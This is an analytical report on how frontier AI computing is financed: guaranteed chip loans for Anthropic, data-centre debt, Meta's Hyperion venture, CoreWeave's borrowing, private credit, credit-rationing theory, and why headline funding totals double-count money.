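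If both of Broadcom's guarantees reached their maximum together, it could owe a little over $70 billion, almost seven times the $10.5 billion of operating cash flow it reported for the quarter to early May. However, its exposure from the June guarantee will be shrinking while its exposure from the newer one grows. Broadcom already had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash, and S&P judged even the first deal slightly harmful to its credit. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, call Broadcom's backing a bigger gamble than similar deals by Nvidia, which has far more money. Moody's considers Broadcom strong but warned that the risk would increase if it made several such deals in a short time.

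Several such deals are planned, however. The platform is meant to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028, according to Apollo (2026). At the June price, the chips would cost about $700 billion, and support from Broadcom in the same proportion would come to $580 billion. Broadcom could hardly guarantee that much, even though its earnings are growing fast and some early loans would be repaid before the last ones started. To finance most of the 20 gigawatts, lenders would have to accept more of the risk that the labs default, or other financially strong companies would have to share the guarantees.

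Broadcom could also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that take the place of rent, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. That is about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Because Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees much of the debt that pays for them and may lend Anthropic some of the rent, its sales figures are poor evidence of how much labs could afford without its help.

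### Five data centres with Google's support

The chips in the June deal will go into data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents for Anthropic. Epoch AI found about $15.2 billion of debt for five sites. The last column shows the debt divided by the power available for computing equipment.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
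| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million |

The debt on these buildings is $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and the debt on the TPUs is at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The total of up to $45 billion is about the same as Epoch AI's separate estimate of $44 billion for the whole upfront cost of a one-gigawatt site, so lenders are paying for nearly all of Anthropic's new cluster. Using five developers also lets construction proceed simultaneously on several sites that already have power connections and permits.

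At each site, a project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic. The lease at Lake Mariner, in New York State, lasts ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time. TeraWulf has promised to fund the buildings until they are complete. If Fluidstack later stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

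The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip loan, even though Google is financially stronger than Broadcom. The rate is probably higher because Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease does, and until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction on time. Epoch AI could not estimate how much Google's support lowered the rate, because Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without it.

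Debt for the chips and buildings totals nearly $50 billion, for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. But about nine-tenths of the project's debt had at least partial support from Broadcom or Google, so it is better evidence of lenders' trust in those two companies than of their trust in Anthropic.

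### Construction loans and the debt that replaces them

Many developers borrow twice for the same building. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the usual sequence. A construction lender assesses the developer's record, the power supply, the permits and the tenant, then makes a fairly short loan. Once the building is earning rent, most of those risks are gone, and the developer can repay the construction loan with longer and often cheaper debt.

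Some developers replace their construction loans with longer-term debt by putting several finished data centres into one vehicle, which sells bonds backed by their combined rent. These bonds often come to 65% to 70% of the buildings' value. Suppose a developer owes $750 million on a construction loan and can borrow 65% of the finished building's value. If the building is valued at $1.2 billion, the developer can borrow $780 million and repay the loan, but at $1 billion it can borrow only $650 million and has to find another $100 million.

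A developer with several projects may also borrow through the parent company that owns them. The parent usually pledges its shares in the project companies as collateral, not the buildings. It repays the loan with cash from the projects, so it may be unable to pay if the projects' own lenders withhold that cash because rent has fallen.

### Hyperion, where the tenant is a strong borrower

In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, with funds run by Blue Owl holding 80% and Meta 20%. The venture raised more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. PIMCO, a bond investor, was the main lender. Meta leases the finished campus, and its rent, which no supplier needed to guarantee, repays the debt in full by 2049.

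Meta itself gives the guarantee. It can leave before 2049, which would normally worry lenders whose loans run until then. So it promised that if it ends or does not renew a lease and certain conditions are met, it will pay the difference between an agreed value and the property's value at that time. If the agreed value were $20 billion and the property were worth $14 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion. Meta also promised to cover construction overruns, according to *Data center financing* (Hughes, 2026), an interview with the infrastructure finance researcher Advait Arun.

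S&P rated the debt A+, one step below Meta's rating. It still paid about 2.25 percentage points more than government bonds, partly because it was long-term and the campus was unfinished. By February 2026 investors were paying $107 for every $100 of the debt. Arun says they were treating it as almost as safe as government debt, but that seems too strong. A 7% rise in the price of such a long-term bond lowers its yield by roughly 0.7 points, so unless government rates had risen, the debt still yielded about 1.5 points more than government bonds.

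Meta could have borrowed the money through ordinary bonds, probably at a lower rate. With the joint venture, it reports a lease and its 20% stake but does not record the $27 billion as its own debt. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". Totals of Meta's own bond sales also exclude the money, as does its capital expenditure at first.

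In July Meta said that the Hyperion campus would grow to five gigawatts and cost more than $50 billion, nearly twice the original estimate, so the 2025 financing covers little more than half of it. Meta is planning a $12 billion data centre in El Paso, Texas, on similar terms, with the investment company BlackRock owning 80%.

### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to hyperscalers and AI developers, has borrowed on much harder terms. According to a November 2025 paper by Arun, which Hughes cites, it had raised more than $12 billion through loans to a special purpose vehicle, secured on its chips and customer contracts. Much of this debt cost 10% to 14%, and one loan cost 17%. CoreWeave may pay less on new loans now.

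Borrowing a billion dollars at 17% costs $170 million a year in interest, compared with $57.5 million at the A2 rate. A cloud company that borrows at 17% to buy chips has to charge labs more to use them, or accept a smaller profit than a competitor that borrows at a lower rate.

Microsoft and Nvidia supplied more than 70% of CoreWeave's revenue, so its largest customers were at least as financially strong as Broadcom. But a customer's contract protects lenders less than a backstop does, because CoreWeave must keep the machines running to get paid, and the customer owes the lenders nothing after the contract ends. CoreWeave also owed $56 billion in rent, due over about a decade. Arun worries that the company has been taking on new debt to repay old debt, which works only while lenders are willing to keep lending.

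| Debt | Who pays the rent or fees | Who else supports it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chips, A2 | Anthropic | Broadcom | 5.75% |
| Anthropic's chips, B | Anthropic | Nobody | 8.5% |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack, with money from Anthropic | Google, once each lease begins | 7.75% |
| Hyperion | Meta | Nobody | About 2.25 points above government bonds |
| CoreWeave's chips | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Nobody | Mostly 10% to 14%, one loan at 17% |

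The rates come from different months and the loans have different lengths, so small differences in rates mean little. Large differences track the financial strength of whoever would have to pay if the deal failed much more closely than the quality of the chips.

### Private credit to AI firms

Much of this lending is private credit, loans that investment funds and insurers negotiate directly with a borrower. In *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees used PitchBook loan records to measure how much private credit goes to AI-related companies. Outstanding loans to these companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion in about a decade, and from less than 1% of all private credit to nearly 8%. About a fifth of private credit funds had lent to at least one such company, but for the average fund these loans were only about 5% of the total.

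They then compared the terms with those of other private loans.

| Average private credit loan | AI-related companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Secured on collateral | 46% of loans | 48% of loans |
| Length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |

The benchmark is a short-term rate that moves with the market, not a government bond yield. The 0.1-point difference was still statistically insignificant after Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for each loan's size, length and collateral and the borrower's age and location.

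Aldasoro and colleagues infer that lenders consider AI companies about as risky as other private borrowers, but share prices imply that these companies will earn extraordinary profits. They argue that either lenders may be underestimating the risks or shareholders may be overestimating future cash flows.

Ordinary loan terms can be consistent with very high share prices, because lenders and shareholders gain from different outcomes. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of failing, a 75% chance of modest success and a 20% chance of becoming enormous. Its shares may be very expensive because of that 20% chance. A lender is repaid the same amount whether the success is modest or enormous, so it will charge about what it charges any company with a 5% chance of failing. The comparison between loan terms and share prices would be more worrying if AI companies failed more often than other borrowers,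 but the loan terms alone can't show whether they do.

The study also uses two definitions of "AI firms". It counts every company that PitchBook places under artificial intelligence, "big data" or cloud technology, including sellers of ordinary data software, but in a chart of debt and capital expenditure the term covers only the five hyperscalers. The companies with very high share prices are mostly different from those with private loans.

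The study's averages are of little use for frontier training. Anthropic's June chip loan is about 200 times the size of the average AI-related loan in the study and would equal about 17% of the study's $200 billion total. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that private credit to AI firms could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The two chip deals of 2026 commit nearly $100 billion to one lab, although banks are providing a large part of that and lenders have not yet paid out most of it.

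### Where these loans can fail

A data centre without electricity earns no rent, but its owner still owes interest on the debt, about $21 million a month on $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Google's support at Lake Mariner does not cover interest during a delay, so the loss falls on TeraWulf, or on the lenders if TeraWulf cannot pay. A strong tenant can remove this problem. Arun describes one deal in which a hyperscaler agreed to start paying rent when the building was finished, even if it had no power.

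Delays are worse for chips, because chips lose value even when unused. At a depreciation rate of 28% a year, $35 billion of racks would lose nearly $1 billion in value in their first month in a warehouse. 张 quotes a person familiar with Anthropic's arrangements who says that the chip leases start only when the data centres are ready. A late building could therefore delay rent on both the chips and the building. Releasing the chip loan in stages limits the damage, because the lenders can hold back money for racks until there is a data centre to install them in.

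Falling chip prices hurt lenders only if the tenant stops paying, but the two would probably happen together. A lab is most likely to stop paying rent if demand for AI turns out much weaker than it expected, and then other labs and cloud companies would want fewer chips too. The vehicle would have to sell a gigawatt of TPUs to a few buyers who knew it had to sell. Valuing the collateral at today's second-hand prices, which reflect a shortage, would greatly overstate what the chips would fetch in such a sale.

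A guarantor could be in financial trouble at the same time as Anthropic. Anthropic is expected to be Broadcom's largest customer for AI computing in 2027, so if Anthropic's failure to pay triggered Broadcom's guarantees, Broadcom would also lose a large part of its sales. Google has more varied income, but it owns about 14% of Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and supports the leases on its data centres, so it would lose in several ways. Lenders with Broadcom's backing in one deal and Google's in another are therefore less diversified than they may think.

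Anthropic is not close to default. The $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September would cover many years of rent on the June chips, though it also has large commitments to other suppliers. But it could lose some of its credit when it needed credit most. According to its prospectus, certain missed payments or other breaches could make much of its chip lease due immediately and limit its use of Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for payment. Rijo found in the contract that any notes issued during such a breach would carry 13% interest instead of 9%.

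Refinancing is a separate risk, because a borrower can pay its rent and interest on time and still be unable to replace a loan that falls due. The June chip loan avoids this risk because the rent repays it in full within five years. Hyperion avoids it too, because one set of bonds covers both construction and the rental period. Arun had expected many data-centre loans to fall due within a short period, but he now thinks long bonds like Hyperion's have made this less urgent for the largest companies. Smaller developers still face the risk. They may have a tenant for ten years, a longer loan and chips that need replacing after five or six years.

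The banks in the $63 billion deal have a similar problem. They plan to sell about half of their loans, roughly $21 billion, to bond investors, possibly as early as the first quarter of 2027. They have promised Anthropic's vehicle a ceiling on its interest rate, so if market rates rise above that ceiling before the sale, they must sell at a loss or keep the loans. A bank that keeps them has less room to lend for the next cluster. Several banks were reportedly already in this position in October, with some selling earlier AI loans at a discount.

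Weaker borrowers have been the first to struggle to raise debt. In October, Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, a smaller cloud company, even after roughly doubling the yield. A week later, investors ordered far more bonds from Meta than it was selling.

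## How much borrowing a training programme can carry

The lenders financing Anthropic's chips would probably refuse to lend the company $3 billion for a single training run. They can sell the chips if Anthropic stops paying rent, but a failed run would leave them nothing to sell, because the chip time and electricity would already be used up.

Debt therefore mostly pays for the machines, and the lab has to find other money to use them. How much can be borrowed against the machines depends on how much cash the lab can commit each year and how long the chips stay useful.

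### Why research makes poor collateral

*The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) explains why research-intensive companies tend to have less debt than others. Lenders prefer "redeployable" assets, which are worth almost as much to another owner. Research produces knowledge, much of it in the heads of employees who can leave, and the rest is usually worth most to the company that produced it. Lenders also want steady repayments, which compete for cash with research that a company can't easily interrupt.

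AI research fits this account only partly. Salaries make up at least half of most companies' research spending, but frontier labs spend much of their money on computing. Another lab or a cloud company can reuse the chips for different work. If a lab borrows $3 billion for chips and defaults after a year, the lender might sell them for about $2.2 billion, assuming they lose 28% of their value a year.

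A successful run does leave a model to sell, and lenders sometimes accept intangible property of this kind as collateral. CFA Institute's *Creditor Rights and Innovation* (2019) summarises evidence that companies pledge patents for substantial loans, and that they borrowed more after court decisions strengthened lenders' rights to those patents. *Patent Collateral, Investor Commitment, and the Market for Venture Lending* finds that lending to start-ups also increased when patents became easier to trade, especially for start-ups whose patents would be useful to other companies.

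A frontier model would be much weaker collateral than a patent because it loses market share so quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

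A model can lose market share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. Large companies probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch unusually easily. Even so, a lender who seized a year-old model would own one that most buyers had already replaced.

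### Why a higher interest rate may not help

A lender could try to cover the risk of a failed run by charging more interest. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed why this can fail. If a company borrows B at interest rate r, its project returns R and it has pledged collateral worth C, the lender receives

the smaller of R + C and B × (1 + r)

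The borrower keeps whatever is left, including all the extra value of a spectacular success.

Suppose a lab with no collateral wants to borrow $3 billion and can choose between two runs, which the lender cannot tell apart.

| | Sound run | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 5% |
| Value if it succeeds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Average value | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

To get its $3 billion back on average from the sound run, the lender must ask for $6 billion if the run succeeds. But the lab then expects to keep $2.0 billion from the sound run and $2.2 billion from the gamble, so it gambles, and the lender recovers $0.3 billion on average. The lab would choose the sound run if it owed less than about $5.6 billion, but then the lender would recover less than $2.8 billion on average. Asking for more than $6 billion makes the gamble even more attractive relative to the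 sound run. No interest rate gets the lender its $3 billion back on average, although the sound run is worth $2 billion more than it costs.

Collateral can solve the problem. If the lab pledges chips worth $2.2 billion, the lender needs only $3.8 billion from a successful run. If the lab gambled, it would now lose its chips 95% of the time, so it expects to gain $2.0 billion from the sound run and only $0.2 billion from the gamble. Equity can solve the problem too. An investor who pays $3 billion for 70% of the project expects $3.5 billion from the sound run, and the lab's 30% is worth twice as much if it chooses the sound run over the gamble.

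Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, notes that later economists also found that the credit shortage in the 1981 model disappears if companies sell shares instead of borrowing. But under other assumptions, investors may ration equity as well.

High interest rates can also drive away careful borrowers, because a lab that expects to repay cares much more about the rate than one that expects to fail. Lenders may therefore prefer to keep the rate down and refuse some applicants, which economists call credit rationing. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, when lenders have more money, they accept more applicants without changing the rate. So the amount labs are able to borrow can change a lot while the interest rate stays steady.

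### Does this apply to a lab with large revenue?

Hall and Lerner found only mixed evidence that large companies pay more to finance research. In one study they cite of American technology companies from 1990 to 2004, cash flow and share sales strongly affected research at young companies but had little effect at mature ones.

Anthropic is young but already has large revenue. Lenders can read its accounts, and its customers test its models every day, so lenders know much more about it than the lenders in the 1981 model know about their borrowers. They still know much less than Anthropic does about its next model, and the company has good reason to keep its research secret from competitors. Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip rent are close to a loan for training, because Anthropic could be using the chips for a training run, but the lender is the chips' seller rather than an ordinary bank.

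A lender can also rely on the whole company's income, as Meta's bondholders do. This is harder with a lab, because its income depends on continued research. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a seventh to a quarter of investment in model versions adds to their total value. The rest replaces value that older versions have lost. Some research spending also builds skills and methods that the lab can use in later models. These skills and methods lose value more slowly than model versions do, at roughly 40% to 50% a year.

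A lab could stop research to repay its lenders, but its revenue would probably soon fall. A lender should therefore count only the cash left after research, which is far less than revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Evidence from other industries supports this caution. Research-intensive companies with a lot of debt suffered more than others when they got into financial trouble, and Hall and Lerner suspect this was because these companies could no longer sustain their research.

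### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site

A company that borrows P at interest rate r and repays it in n equal yearly payments pays each year

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Each payment covers the year's interest and repays some of the debt. On $30 billion borrowed for five years at 7%, the payment is $7.3 billion a year. Interest makes up $2.1 billion of the first payment and about $0.5 billion of the last.

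The table applies the formula to an illustrative site that has one gigawatt of power for computing equipment and is financed entirely with debt. The interest rates are close to those on the loans for Anthropic's chips and data centres.

| Part of the site | Upfront cost | Loan | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | $30 billion | 5 years at 7% | $7.3 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $12 billion | 15 years at 7.75% | $1.4 billion |
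| Electricity, staff, repairs and other running costs | — | — | $1.3 billion |
| **Total** | **$42 billion** | | **$10.0 billion** |

A training run that used the whole site for four months would therefore cost about $3.3 billion.

The upfront cost is between Epoch AI's two estimates of $38 billion and $44 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. At $50 billion, with both loans scaled up, the site would cost about $11.7 billion a year and the run $3.9 billion.

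Buildings and power equipment make up 29% of the example's upfront cost. That share may be slightly low, since the law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30% to 50% of a data centre's capital cost. The research firm Bernstein attributes close to a third of spending to mechanical and electrical systems, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

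The yearly total is also higher than the $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's model, mostly because the example's upfront price and running costs are higher. The loan terms explain almost none of the difference. Epoch AI's model counts 24% of the price of servers and networking and 13% of the price of facilities as a cost each year. At those rates, this site's equipment and buildings would cost $8.8 billion a year, compared with $8.7 billion in the table.

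Chip rents provide another check. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report on the rental market, equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A one-gigawatt site would then hold about 480,000 chips and cost $2.40 per chip-hour if every chip ran all year. A Korean report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), says the slightly older B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on one trading platform in September 2026. That was a short-term price during a shortage, and large labs with long contracts pay less, but a site's owner can make a good profit while such prices last.

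### Chip life matters more than the interest rate

The next table changes only the chip loan.

| Chip loan | Yearly chip payment | Whole site, per year | Four-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 7% | $7.3 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 years at 10% | $7.9 billion | $10.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 5 years at 17% | $9.4 billion | $12.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 3 years at 7% | $11.4 billion | $14.1 billion | $4.7 billion |
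| 7 years at 7% | $5.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $2.7 billion |

Raising the interest rate from 7% to 10% adds about 8% to the chip payment, while shortening the loan from five years to three adds about 56%. Even at 17%, the highest rate CoreWeave reportedly paid on one of its older chip loans, the five-year payment is lower than the three-year payment at 7%. The loan's length matters more because interest is only $6.6 billion of the $36.6 billion the borrower pays over five years at 7%. The rest repays the price of the chips, and a shorter loan spreads that over fewer years.

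Epoch AI's model gives a similar result. Its estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

In the dispute over how long chips last, Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that better software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip run at two to three times its original speed.

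A chip can also become uneconomic while it still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so where power is scarce, an old chip takes up power that a better one could use. Suppose after three years the example site's chips bring in $9 billion a year, and new ones would bring in $20 billion on the same power. Replacing them would add $11 billion a year in revenue and $7.3 billion a year in loan payments. The owner should probably replace them, but would still owe $13.2 billion on the old chips. It would have to sell them, move them to a site with spare power or make payments on both sets for two years.

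Rental prices so far suggest that chips have a longer useful life. By March 2026, a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost $2.35 an hour, up from $1.70 the previous October. Some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. On the trading platform in the Korean report, the H100's price rose 22% to $3.28 in the month to early September.

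Lenders can't rely on those rental prices lasting for a whole loan, or even agree on what they are. In mid-October, an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In an article on chip loans, SemiAnalysis notes that lenders have no good reference for what chips will be worth when a loan ends, and no active market where they could insure against a fall in rents.

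### How large a loan the lab's payments can support

Lenders usually want the borrower to have more cash than the payments require. Debt-service cover is the cash available for loan payments divided by the payments due. If C is the cash available each year and k is the cover that lenders demand, the largest loan is

(C ÷ k) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

At 7% interest over five years, each dollar of yearly payment supports $4.10 of debt. The table shows how much debt $7.3 billion a year of contracted cash, after running costs, can support.

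| Cover | 3-year loan | 5-year loan | 7-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $19.2 billion | $30.0 billion | $39.4 billion |
| 1.20 | $16.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $32.9 billion |
| 1.35 | $14.2 billion | $22.2 billion | $29.2 billion |

CoreWeave's loans show that these levels are realistic. The company needs projected cover of about 1.20 to draw money from an $8.5 billion loan it arranged in March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026). Its $2.6 billion loan from August requires at least 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

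At a cover of 1.20, lenders would supply $35 billion of the example site's $42 billion, and at 1.35 only $31 billion. The owner could put in the remaining $7 billion to $11 billion as equity, or it could borrow the full $42 billion and charge the lab more. The lab would then pay $11.7 billion a year at a cover of 1.20 and $13.0 billion at 1.35, so the four-month run would cost $3.9 billion or $4.3 billion. If all goes well, the owner keeps the extra as profit. A strong guarantor such as Broadcom can persuade lenders to accept less protection from the owner, which helps explain how the June vehicle for Anthropic's chips could borrow nearly all of its money.

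Contract length also matters. CoreWeave's August loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three. At an interest rate of 9% or 10%, three years of equal payments would repay only about 65% of a loan that five years of the same payments would repay in full. Repaying the rest depends on customers renewing or new ones replacing them. At a cover of 1.35, three years of contracted cash would repay almost 90% of the loan, but only if the lenders could take all of it and leave nothing for the owner.

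Kirkland (2026), a law firm that advised CoreWeave on the loan, attributes the longer term to lenders' confidence in demand for chips. Lenders still charged CoreWeave 5.5 percentage points above a floating benchmark rate, up from the 4.25 to 4.5 points the banks first offered. The March loan, which had stronger contracts behind it, cost 2.25 points above the benchmark.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much more a lab could borrow against its own income. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, after research costs. If that continued for a year, the annual profit of $10 billion would support a five-year loan of about $30 billion at 7% with a cover of 1.35, enough for the chips at one such site. But if revenue were 10% lower and costs stayed the same, quarterly profit would fall to $0.8 billion and the loan to less than $10 billion. Anthropic's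 large cash reserves might persuade lenders to accept lower cover.

### Who makes the payments

If the lab keeps the whole site for research, it needs $10 billion a year from investors or from other parts of its business. If customers use half the site and pay only for that half, the lab still needs $5 billion. To cover the whole site, those customers' payments must leave $10 billion after the lab's other costs of serving them, twice the cost of the computing they use.

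A successful lab can charge that much. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was more than five times what it spent on computing for customers, although most of the difference went to research computing and salaries.

New sites may take time to reach that point. In the next table, customers use half the site throughout, but the lab's income from them starts low.

| Year | Loan payments and running costs | Left from customers' payments after other costs | Needed from elsewhere |
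|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $12 billion | — |
| 5 | $10 billion | $12 billion | — |

Without debt, the lab would have needed $42 billion before the first chip was running. Because it borrows, it needs $16 billion from investors over three years, and customers pay the other $34 billion of the five-year, $50 billion bill. The loans spread the cost of the site over time, but investors and customers still pay the whole bill. If income from customers stays at $2 billion a year, investors have to provide $40 billion, almost the price of the site.

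The lab could borrow again to cover the early shortfalls, but it would have to repay that money too. If it borrowed the first year's $8 billion at 9% and added the interest to the debt, it would owe about $11.3 billion by the end of the fifth year.

Sharing the site with customers also limits the lab's training runs. A four-month run on the remaining half costs about $1.7 billion and does half as much computation as a run on the whole site. The lab could take back the customers' half for four months, but if those customers were bringing in $10 billion a year after other costs, it would lose $3.3 billion. Including that lost income, a full-site run would cost about $5 billion.

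The $5 billion a year spent on the research half also has to pay for experiments. If the lab spent 10% to 23% of it on the final runs that produce its released models, the range found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, those runs would get only about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion a year. A lab with one such site would have to cut its experiments sharply to afford even the half-site run.

After five years the chip loan is repaid, but $9.4 billion of debt remains on the site's buildings and power equipment. If the old chips still earn enough, the lab could keep them and pay only $2.7 billion a year. To train at the frontier, though, it would probably need new chips, and would have to borrow another $30 billion to buy them at the same price.

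## Why the funding totals cannot be added together

Suppose a cloud company sells $10 billion of bonds and uses the money to buy new shares in an AI lab. The lab spends it on renting the cloud company's computers, and the cloud company spends the rent on chips. The same $10 billion then appears in the totals for debt issuance, venture funding, cloud revenue and capital expenditure. Adding the four totals would count it as $40 billion, although the bondholders supplied only $10 billion.

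### Counting each dollar once

A sources-and-uses table avoids this error. It lists where each company's cash comes from and where it goes. Payments between companies in the group cancel out, leaving only the cash that entered or left the group.

| | Sources of cash | Uses of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $10 billion from bondholders, $10 billion of rent | $10 billion for the lab's shares, $10 billion for chips |
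| Lab | $10 billion from the cloud company | $10 billion of rent |
| Both together | $10 billion from bondholders | $10 billion for chips |

Each of the four statistics is correct and useful by itself, but their sum is wrong. Venture funding measures what the lab raised, and capital expenditure measures what the cloud company spent on equipment.

The result also depends on which companies are in the group. Suppose the chip designer uses $3 billion of its $10 billion to buy shares in the lab, as Nvidia has done with several labs. Venture funding rises by $3 billion, but no new outside money has arrived. If the group includes the chip designer, that payment cancels out too.

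The same mistake can occur across several years. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example costs $42 billion to build, and the lab pays about $10 billion a year to use it. Adding the construction cost to five years of the lab's payments gives $92 billion, but most of those payments reimburse the owner for the $42 billion.

The five hyperscalers' $301 billion of bonds pays for part of the $777 billion that analysts expected them to invest in 2026, so adding the two figures would count the borrowed money twice. Venture funding overlaps with both figures, because hyperscalers supply some of the labs' money and get much of it back as rent.

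### Money received, promised and merely possible

A sources-and-uses table works only for cash that has already moved. Many headline figures describe cash that should move later, or that will move only if something goes wrong. The accompanying table gives an example of each, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026).

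| Kind of figure | Example | Amount | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | Amazon's investments in Anthropic up to June 2026 | $18 billion | Nothing |
| Cash promised | Anthropic's minimum spending on Amazon's cloud up to April 2036 | $110 billion | Amazon has to deliver the computing capacity |
| Maximum that could fall due | Nvidia's guarantee for a data-centre campus in Ohio | $105 billion | The tenant has to default |

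The sum of these amounts, $233 billion, does not measure how much money is available. Anthropic can spend the $18 billion now. The $110 billion is about $11 billion a year for ten years, and Anthropic still has to find most of it. Nvidia's guarantee grows as each lease at the campus begins and then shrinks over 20 years, and Nvidia may never pay any of it.

### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of obligations that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle did not record as debt. Lichtenberg reported that the total included more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. The other $2 trillion or more was residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which commit a company to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

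The obligations, before discounting, total almost four times the seven companies' recorded debt of about $800 billion. The Federal Reserve warns that the two are "not directly comparable", partly because it did not discount the obligations. Discounting converts a future payment into the smaller sum that would grow to match it if invested today.

Suppose a company borrows $11.5 billion at 6% and repays it in 20 yearly payments of $1 billion. It reports $11.5 billion of debt. A lease with the same payments would add $20 billion to the Federal Reserve's count, because reported debt excludes future interest while rent includes the landlord's financing costs. If the lease starts in three years, its value today is only about $9.6 billion, less than half the amount counted.

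A purchase contract also differs from debt because the company will receive chips or electricity in return for its payments, whereas a company with debt has already spent the money. The contract is an ordinary future cost if the company needs what it is buying, but it becomes a burden if demand falls and the company has to pay for things it can't use.

The Federal Reserve published the total but not each company's share. Cape Fear Advisors, a firm that analyses company accounts, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings for dates close to the end of June.

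| Kind of obligation | Amount | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$3.18 trillion** | |

Guarantees for other companies were therefore only about 4% of the total. Nearly all the rest was the companies' own future rent and purchases. Some of that spending has little to do with AI, because Alphabet's contracts also cover content such as video rights.

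The reconstruction is approximate. Its lease figure is about $140 billion higher than the one Cape Fear Advisors read from the Federal Reserve's chart, and the Federal Reserve has not said exactly which contracts it included. These differences are too small to change the 4% figure much.

Newer guarantees matter more, because two deals in four months more than doubled the amount these companies had guaranteed. Nvidia's August guarantee for the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will be the tenant, raised the share to about 7%. Broadcom's support for the October chip loan, about $43.5 billion, would raise it to about 8%.

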